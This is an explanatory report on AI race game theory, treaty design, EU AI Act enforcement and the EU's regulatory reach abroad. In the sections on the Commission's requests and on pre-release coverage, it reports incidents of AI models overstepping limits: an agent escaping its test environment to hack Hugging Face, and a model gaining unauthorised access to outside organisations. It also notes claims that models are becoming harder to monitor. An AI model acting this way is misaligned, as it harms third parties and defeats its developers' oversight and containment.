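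| Situation | What the countries do | What an international body could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause out of self-interest | Little, because they would pause anyway |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Evidence that the other is pausing |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, the laggard races | Pressure on the laggard, or compensation |
| Preemption | Both race | Only a change in the payoffs would help |

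The race in the last row is most likely when the countries are nearly level, because sacrificing a little safety could decide who wins. Pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller or when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing polls and statements by AI researchers. But public concern is only indirect evidence of how governments see their interests, and a government that worries about a catastrophe can worry even more about its rival.

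### What an institution can alter

Two governments could exchange information or threaten each other with sanctions without creating an organisation. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, explain why states often create one anyway, and identify centralisation and independence as the two key properties of formal organisations. Centralisation means that a single permanent staff manages the states' joint activities, and independence means that this staff has some freedom to act without the states' direct control. Third countries, and perhaps China itself, might find an accusation that China is cheating more credible from an independent organisation's inspector than from an American one, who has an obvious motive to make it.

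**Information about cheating.** In the assurance game above, each country holds back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other is doing the same. Inspections that raise both countries' confidence from 40% to 60% could therefore end the race without changing any payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspections would have no effect on their own, because each country would accelerate even if it were certain that the other was holding back.

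Coe and Vaynman, whose research Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms control is so rare because the information a state must reveal to prove that it is complying may also threaten its security. A neutral inspector who reported only whether a country was complying could solve this problem. But Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that it is extremely difficult to find one whom all the major powers would trust. They propose that devices built into AI chips take over part of the inspector's role.

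**Penalties.** In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gains 1 point by accelerating if its rival holds back and 2 points if its rival accelerates. A penalty of between 1 and 2 points for accelerating would turn the game into an assurance game. A penalty of more than 2 points would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.

In *The economics of international agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1995) uses a similar example, with a penalty of 2. He then explains that treaties rarely work this way because no third party can enforce an agreement between states. A country can take a treaty partner to the International Court of Justice, but the partner doesn't have to defend itself there, and nobody can force it to accept a punishment. The EU can fine companies in its own market, but neither player in these models is a company.

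**Side payments.** A transfer from the winner to the loser makes winning less important. If the winner in the first table had to give the loser 2.5 of its 10 points, the payoffs for winning and losing would be 7.5 and 4.5. A player would then gain only 0.75 points by accelerating, less than the shared cost of 1, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. But the winner would have to pay after it became much stronger than everyone else, so the loser would have little reason to believe the promise. Payments during the agreement, such as access to chips or existing AI models, would be more credible.

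Some treaties combine several of these tools. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the last chapter of Barrett's 1995 study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes a treaty that the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (on behalf of Canada) signed in 1911 to save the North Pacific fur seal. It banned hunting at sea. The ban mainly hurt Canada and Japan, so the United States and Russia gave them part of the yearly catch on land. Officials could board suspected ships. If the parties couldn't settle a violation among themselves, any of them could end the treaty, which would have returned all four to ruinous competition. The treaty didn't need a strong central organisation, but only four states had to agree, and a ship hunting seals is easier to recognise than a forbidden training run.

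In an assurance game, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and a public declaration can help each country to expect restraint from the other, even if it carries no penalties. Game theorists call such a shared expectation a focal point. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that informal bodies offer states a low-risk forum for creating focal points. States use these bodies instead of formal organisations when they need more speed, flexibility or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would sign a declaration without penalties and then accelerate, because it does better by racing whatever the other does.

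### A worked example: how detection keeps an agreement stable

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calculates when two rival powers would keep an agreement on AI. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small processor that can prove how the chip has been used. An international body would set the standard for these devices and oversee their production.

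In their model, one side may secretly break the agreement. Once the other side notices, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe and q is the defector's chance of winning an otherwise safe race, then:

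**value of defecting = q × (1 − p) × W**

The agreement is stable as long as defecting is worth less than 1, the value of keeping the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest W = 1.5 and p = 0.10 as reasonable figures. With these figures, if the defector has a 75% chance of winning, defecting is worth 0.75 × 0.90 × 1.5, or about 1.01, slightly more than keeping the agreement. With a 60% chance, it is worth only 0.81. The agreement stops being stable when the defector's chance of winning reaches about 74%.

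Faster detection lowers q, the defector's chance of winning. If the other side notices a violation at once, both start the race nearly level and q is close to 50%. The longer the cheating stays hidden, the larger the defector's lead. Suppose, as an illustration, that each month of secret work adds 5 percentage points to q. If inspectors discovered a violation after two months, q would be 60% and the agreement would hold, but if they took five months, q would reach 75% and cheating would be worthwhile. Inspectors can therefore sustain the agreement without preventing or punishing violations, as long as they detect them before the defector's lead grows too large.

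The result is sensitive to the value of winning, W. If W is 2 instead of 1.5, the highest safe value of q falls from 74% to about 56%, and even quick detection leaves little margin. A greater risk of catastrophe, p, raises the limit again, to about 75% when W = 2 and p = 0.33. Aarne and Petrie base their 10% risk loosely on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Governments may not share that estimate.

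A country that is ahead is harder to persuade to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning, staying outside the agreement is worth 0.80 × 0.90 × 1.5, or 1.08, so it wouldn't join an agreement worth 1. Aarne and Petrie point out that the laggard could offer concessions. In this example, the concessions would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader by more than 8%. An international body could help negotiate such a deal and check that the laggard delivers what it promised.

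The body could also go beyond detection with what Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset-based agreement, under which the chips themselves would block forbidden work. This would stop most violations, but a state that got around the rules would have a larger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. If the agreement relies on detection alone, each side keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, and a very dangerous race could start suddenly if the agreement collapsed.

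The most doubtful assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Suppose that losing is worth 0.5 and the defector has a 60% chance of winning. The expected value of defecting then rises from 0.81 to 0.90 × (0.60 × 1.5 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 0.99, and an agreement that looked comfortably stable becomes barely stable.

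### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

With more than two countries, each one can also stay out of an agreement and let the others make the sacrifices. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concludes that when many countries share a resource, an agreement that no third party can enforce can achieve little more than the countries would separately.

In Barrett's basic model, identical countries can each reduce pollution at their own expense. Every country benefits from the total reduction, even if it contributes nothing. Countries that join an agreement choose the reductions that are best for the members as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Any country can join or leave, and members keep their promises. An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Barrett's report for the FAO gives an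 example with ten countries.

| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the agreement has three members, an outsider gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The agreement therefore stops growing at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain, although all ten countries would be far better off if everyone joined.

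The number three comes from this model's particular cost and benefit curves. With other curves, a stable agreement can include anywhere from no countries to all of them, but in Barrett's models large agreements are stable only when cooperation adds little. This is because members can punish a country that leaves only weakly, by reducing their own efforts, which also hurts them. Threatening to stop cooperating forever would be a stronger punishment, but it isn't credible because every country would eventually prefer to renegotiate.

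The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, seems to contradict this result, since nearly every country has joined and the obligations are strict. Barrett argued in 1995 that many countries would have acted anyway. A 1988 US government study estimated that the United States would gain $1,373 billion from meeting the protocol's obligations even if no other country did, at a cost of $21 billion. But the protocol also bans trade in the restricted substances with non-members. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett describes this ban as a way to deter free riders, one that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change lacked. A treaty's designers can thus lower the payoff of staying out, as long as the members have something outsiders want.

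In that later work, Barrett also argues that the main obstacle is getting states to join, not making them comply. In his model, the worst a member can do is act as if it had left, so a punishment severe enough to stop it from leaving will also stop it from cheating. This holds only if the others can see what it does. Aarne and Petrie use their model to show that secret cheating is a separate danger in an AI race.

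Barrett's result still leaves room for a useful AI treaty, because an agreement between two countries can be stable and very valuable. An AI treaty would mainly need the United States and China, not all 193 UN members, at least while few other countries have enough compute to compete. A treaty that every UN member was willing to sign might require very little of those two. But free riding on AI could be more harmful than in Barrett's example, where outsiders keep polluting, because a country outside an AI treaty could use the members' pause to overtake them.

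Later work has also questioned how general the result is. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, assume that members cooperate only partly instead of doing everything that would benefit the group. They find that an agreement can then become large, and can grow over time from a small start. States may therefore have to choose between a small agreement with strong obligations and a large one with weak obligations.

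### Do institutions only reflect the great powers?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer would doubt that any of these institutions changes much. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) argues that institutions reflect the distribution of power and the interests of the strongest states, and have little or no influence of their own. On this view, the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union, rather than NATO, kept the peace in Europe during the Cold War, and NATO was an American tool for managing that balance. Mearsheimer also objects that theories of cooperation concentrate on cheating, when states also worry that a rival will gain more than they do.

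Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They agree that states create institutions to serve their interests and that power shapes the result, but argue that institutions can still provide information, make promises more credible and give states a focal point for coordination. If institutions had no effect, it would be hard to explain why governments keep investing in them. Keohane and Martin accept that relative gains matter in some circumstances, but say institutions can help by showing how the gains are divided.

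In an assurance game, an inspectorate could reflect the interests of both the United States and China and still change what they do, because neither would dare to hold back without it. In a prisoner's dilemma, Mearsheimer's position is stronger, because someone has to penalize a great power and there may be no other state able and willing to do so.

Relative gains are a serious problem in an AI race because, in Abraham and colleagues' model, the gap between winning and losing drives the race. Even a perfectly monitored agreement could fail if one side thought it would lock in the other's lead. Evidence that an international body works is also hard to interpret. If the United States and China founded an AI inspectorate and then slowed down, the inspectorate might have made the slowdown possible, or they might have founded it because they had already decided to slow down. A better test would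 be a case in which one of them wanted to speed up again but changed its decision because of the inspectorate's findings.

### What models omit when they simplify the EU and the UN

An analyst could add an international body to these models as a fixed rule, such as "a country that cheats loses 3 points". In the prisoner's dilemma above, that would be enough to make both countries hold back. In practice, though, officials have to decide whether to apply the rule. If they applied it half the time, the expected penalty would be 1.5 points, which would only produce an assurance game. If they applied it a quarter of the time, the expected penalty would be 0.75 points, and both countries would go on accelerating. If the penalty needed a Security Council decision, either the United States or China could veto it, reducing the probability to zero.

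Treating the EU or the UN instead as a third player with a single set of aims hides the bargaining inside it. An EU government that hosts an AI company or a chip manufacturer has different payoffs from one that only buys AI services, and Washington or Beijing could offer it a separate deal before a vote. A model with a single European player could not represent such an offer, or the influence the Commission gains by drafting proposals.

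Domestic politics also affects which kind of institution states choose. Roger (2016) argues in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that states often choose informal organisations because these let officials in powerful countries keep control of their international work and help politicians get around opponents at home. An AI body might therefore be weak because particular officials wanted it to be, even if a stronger one would have made both countries safer.

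Abraham and colleagues leave companies out of their model because they assume that countries guide what their firms do. This is the most important omission in the case of the EU, which regulates AI developers directly. Suppose an American company would gain $5 billion by releasing a model early but lose $8 billion in European sales if doing so broke EU rules. It might delay the release even though the payoffs of the American and Chinese governments hadn't changed. A model with only two governments can't show this effect.

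## What can the EU require AI developers to do?

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine an AI developer, demand information from it, test its models and restrict their sale in the EU. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

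### Which models the Act covers

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. This definition includes no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, typically takes about that much computation.

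The number is only an indication, because a model that can only transcribe speech or play chess isn't general-purpose, however much computation went into it. The guidelines don't bind developers, since only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

The duties apply to the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a model as a free download or through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model, can count as placing it on the market. The duties apply wherever the company is based, but a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act does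 not cover AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act has stricter rules for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

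Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations (6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13), just over the threshold. With half as much data, the same model would stay below it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data. This matters because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same compute.

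Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main training run starts. For example, a company that decided on 1 March to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, probably months before the model was ready to sell. If it didn't, the Commission could designate the model anyway and fine the company.

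A developer can argue that its model is an exception, for instance because its test scores are well below those of the most advanced models. The developer must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have removed the danger, because in its view a model that needs safeguards still poses a systemic risk.

### What the developer must then do

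Article 53 lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or provide the explanation to companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

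For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds further duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU that come from the model's development, sale or use.
- It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

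According to Recital 114, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, the provider does this testing itself or hires someone to do it, in particular before the model first goes on the market. Article 55 doesn't set a level of danger at which a model becomes illegal. The developer therefore first judges whether its model is safe enough, and the Commission has to show that this judgement was inadequate.

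### The code of practice

The duties are so general that a company could be unsure whether it has met them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, turns them into specific measures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it promise to write a safety framework and to give the AI Office a report on each such model.

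Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral had signed the code of practice by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no major Chinese developer was on the list at that time. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The European Commission states in a note on the start of enforcement that most relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it.

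Signing the code changes how a company can prove that it has fulfilled its duties, but not the duties themselves. A signatory can point to the code, while a company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it has found another adequate method. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, the way following an official European technical standard would, but the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which hasn't signed, should probably expect more questions than its competitors, since the AI Office has less information about how the company manages risks.

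### The enforcement powers, step by step

The Commission prefers to begin with talks it calls "technical compliance dialogues", which it held with developers throughout the first year. It can use its formal powers if these aren't enough.

**Requests for information.** Article 91 lets the Commission ask for the documentation that a provider must keep, and for anything else needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and name the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write.

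**Evaluations.** If the information a developer provides is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The scientific panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

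**Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article doesn't require this for a withdrawal, a much harsher measure that needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". A company forced to withdraw its model without an evaluation would surely argue in court that the Commission had acted disproportionately. The provider can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make these binding and close the case.

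A recall would work much better against a model that a company runs only on its own servers, because the company can cut off European customers. If the company has released the model's weights, it can take down the official copy but not the copies on other people's computers.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores or misleads the Commission, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a corrective measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

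Although Article 93 uses only the word "requests", a company that refuses one risks a fine. But the article doesn't let the Commission itself switch off a model. If a developer kept selling a model in Europe after an order to withdraw it, the Commission would have to fine the company and hope it complied. Many European customers would probably stop using the model before then, because few banks or hospitals would want to depend on a product the Commission had declared too dangerous to sell.

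### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which was published on 26 August and dates them to that week. Some accounts therefore date the requests too late, to 29 August or 1 September. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published on 1 September, is an example of the later coverage.

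Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

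The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't reply to such a request will receive another one, and it risks a fine for not responding only if it ignores that one too. Similarly, under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer a formal decision. A developer could therefore gain some time by not answering the first request.

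By October the Commission was also asking about particular incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, describes two from that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

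*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These requests have produced no public findings so far. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". By late November, it had not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission would go further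 if necessary. Three months is a short time for such an investigation, so the lack of a penalty doesn't prove that the Commission is unwilling to impose one.

### What the Act covers before release

When the enforcement powers began, *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Unlike new medicines, AI models do not need approval under the Act. Once a developer has notified the Commission and fulfilled its own duties, it can start selling a model without waiting for an answer.

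What the Act requires at each earlier stage is partly a matter of interpretation.

| Stage | Developer's duties | Commission's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to train a model above 10^25 operations for the EU market | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Designate the model and fine a developer that doesn't notify |
| Training and testing that model | Assess risks and protect the model, on the Commission's reading | Ask questions; a right to demand access is doubtful |
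| Using a model only for research, with no release | Probably none | Probably none |
| Using a model with systemic risk in other internal work | Probably all | Probably all |
| Selling the model in the EU | All | All |

A company that wanted to keep the Commission away from an unreleased model could cite the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds the same exclusion in Article 2(8), which sets the scope of the whole Act. Under Recital 97, a provider's duties apply once the model is on the market.

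The Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large training run that gives the model its general abilities, and to include everything the developer later does to the model. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout. The duty to notify supports this view, because requiring notice before the end of training would make little sense if the Act ignored unreleased models. But this duty gives the AI Office much less than a right to inspect. The reason given in Recital 112 is modest: notice helps the Office anticipate new models and lets developers start talking to it early.

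The Court of Justice hasn't settled whether the Commission's powers cover models still in development. The Commission's position is strongest once a model is on the market, when the Commission can ask how the company tested and protected it during training. If the Commission demanded access to a model that was still in development, the developer would have a serious argument for refusing. The strongest measures in Article 93 of the AI Act all concern a model's availability on the market, and the article doesn't mention stopping a training run.

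The AI Act can also apply to models that a company uses only internally. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also excludes these models from the internal-use exemption. For example, a company that used its own frontier model to screen job applicants in Europe would probably have to follow the rules even if it never sold the model.

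The law's coverage is weakest for a frontier model that a company keeps for research, such as designing its next model. This model could be as dangerous as one on sale, because someone could steal it or it could escape the company's control. But the developer could argue that the research exclusion takes the model out of the definition altogether, so the word "always" in the recital would not apply. This argument might well succeed, because recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles.

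Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to an AI agent's escape from a testing environment and its hack of Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny. If the agent ran on a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission has a good case. If the model was unreleased, OpenAI could argue that it was still doing research. The Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU, Cornelißen notes. OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, which suggests that the company at least thought it prudent to act as though the law applied.

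### Would the largest possible fine deter a developer?

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so a fine in 2026 could reach 3% of that, or about $12 billion. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, mainly on servers and data centres. The maximum fine would equal about seven weeks of that spending.

This calculation counts the revenue of the whole group, including advertising, which is how the law firm Freshfields interprets the rule in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*. A company that only develops AI would have a much lower maximum. If its revenue tripled within a year, a fine based on the preceding year could be no more than 1% of its current revenue. For developers with revenue below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of their revenue. A start-up with revenue of €20 million could in theory be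 fined three quarters of that.

Such fines should deter a company from neglecting duties that are cheap to fulfil. Suppose that answering the Commission's questions properly costs Alphabet $5 million. Even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cost it $120 million on average, so it should answer. The past year gives some indirect support for this. Euractiv reported that while the Commission couldn't yet impose fines, many developers published only a cursory summary of their training data or none at all. If the companies that received requests in August now publish proper summaries, the threat of a fine will probably be part of the reason.

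The threat of a fine is weaker when breaking the rules is very profitable. If Alphabet could gain $5 billion by releasing a model before finishing the required safety work, the expected fine would outweigh the gain only if Alphabet saw at least a 41% chance of receiving the maximum. The real chance is probably far lower, because the Commission would have to discover the violation, prove at least negligence, and keep the fine proportionate to the offence. The open letter to EU leaders points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results. A company that expects to win the AI race might also value an early release at far more than $5 billion.

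For decisions of that size, losing European customers is a more serious threat than a fine. A company pays a fine once, but a withdrawal reduces its revenue for as long as it lasts and gives competitors time to take its place. The Commission could also order a withdrawal while the model is still causing harm, without first proving that the company was negligent. But this would take a useful product away from European businesses, so the Commission would be under pressure to settle for binding commitments instead.

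## How far does the EU's influence reach beyond its borders?

The AI Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, but a company that changes a model to comply with European law might sell that version everywhere. This is one form of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad because firms or governments find it worthwhile to adopt them. The EU also has some leverage over the supply of chips, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. But Europe gets most of its AI chips, cloud services and frontier models from American companies, and the US government has repeatedly threatened tariffs over EU digital rules.

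### The conditions for a Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012, gives five conditions for it. The market must be so large that companies don't want to lose it. The regulator needs the expertise and authority to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, because otherwise obeying them would change nothing abroad. They must target something that can't easily move, such as consumers, who mostly stay where they live, rather than capital, which investors can move to another country. Making different versions of a product for different regions must be costly.

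In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's ideas to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. They tentatively predicted that companies would sell some EU-compliant products worldwide and that other governments would copy parts of the law. Their firmest forecasts were about "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, but nobody can test these yet because EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk uses. The draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that lawmakers might add some, which they did, and that the Brussels effect might extend to these models too.

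Frontier models clearly meet the first and third conditions. Most of their developers signed the code of practice rather than give up the European market, and the Act's rules are strict.

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected the EU to have high regulatory capacity. The EU has the legal powers, but the Commission hasn't yet used the strongest of them on a general-purpose model. Companies therefore don't know how much safety work the Commission will consider enough, so they can't yet adopt its standard worldwide.

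EU rules affect both AI developers and their European customers, but the developers can leave more easily. The customers have few European alternatives. *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, a commentary by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), describes Mistral as the EU's only developer of frontier models. The developers train their models in the United States and sell them over the internet, so if they left Europe, they would lose revenue there but give up few factories or offices.

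### One version or two?

The fifth condition depends on D, the cost of making and maintaining a separate European version, and L, the profit a company would lose by selling the European version everywhere. The company will sell one version worldwide if L is smaller than D. But it will leave Europe if the smaller of D and L, plus the ordinary cost of complying, is greater than its European profit.

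The table shows this for a company with a European profit of $1,000 million a year. The figures are invented.

| Requirement | D ($ million) | L ($ million) | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out training data whose owners object | 500, for a second training run | 300, because the model is slightly worse | One version worldwide |
| Label AI-generated images | 2 | 30 | Labels only in Europe |
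| Spend three more months on testing | 250, in delayed European sales | 2,000, in delayed sales elsewhere | Later release in Europe |

The first row is an example of what Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", where a company has to change something basic at the start of development and then maintain two products. A label is much easier to add or remove at the end, but Siegmann and Anderljung still saw a modest chance that labels would spread, because people might come to regard removing them as dishonest.

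Several of the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk are hard to confine to one region. If a company sells the same model worldwide, protecting it against theft for Europe protects it everywhere, and any dangerous behaviour found in testing for Europe is also a danger elsewhere. But these duties mainly change what a company knows and how it works, so it could learn of a risk through a European test and add a safeguard only for European users.

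Washington has also changed access to AI models worldwide. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its latest models, because there were possible ways around the models' safeguards. According to APCO's *AI Access as a Geopolitical Risk* (2026), Anthropic couldn't reliably tell American users from foreign ones, so it restricted access globally. Siegmann and Anderljung had considered such a "Washington effect" unlikely because they didn't expect the United States to pass stricter laws than the EU, but this one took only an order to one company. The case is weaker evidence about whether companies would split products between Europe and America, because a company can identify a user's country much more easily than a user's nationality.

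### Have companies changed their products worldwide?

The iPhone's charging port is a clear example of the Brussels effect. After the EU required a common charger, Apple switched to USB-C worldwide in 2023, because making two designs would have cost more than making one.

An equally clear case involving a frontier model is hard to find. Signatories of the code of practice must write safety frameworks, which usually cover a model wherever the company sells it. But Anthropic and OpenAI published such frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did in 2024, before the code existed. The code therefore partly formalized what the leading companies were already doing. It may still make those promises harder to abandon, especially when competition increases, but the only visible sign would be that companies kept them.

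Meta and Apple are clearer examples of companies treating Europe differently. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies with their main office there, though they could use products that others had built with the models. In September 2025 Apple launched live translation through its AirPods but withheld the feature from EU users until December.

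Both cases involved laws other than the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies can favour their own products. Meta had already withheld an earlier model in 2024, complaining of unpredictable European regulation, while it was in dispute with data protection authorities over training data. A company deciding whether to launch in Europe considers all these laws together, so the AI Act's influence abroad depends partly on laws that have little to do with AI safety. Both cases also suggest that companies can split AI products by region fairly cheaply.

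### Have other governments copied the law?

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways EU rules can enter foreign law. A government may think the EU's text is a good model. The EU may promote its approach in international negotiations. Companies that already follow EU rules may face little extra burden if their own government adopts them too. The EU may also offer benefits, such as easier trade, to governments that adopt its rules. They considered China more likely than the United States to copy the AI Act, because China had borrowed from EU laws before.

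South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, copies much of the structure of the EU's law. It has special duties for "high-impact" uses of AI, requires labels on AI-generated content, makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative and uses training compute to identify the most advanced models. But its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is too small to deter a company as large as Google.

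It is harder to tell whether the EU influenced California. SB 53, a state law signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. These duties are similar to those in the EU's code of practice, which appeared two months earlier. However, California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, so the idea didn't have to come from the EU.

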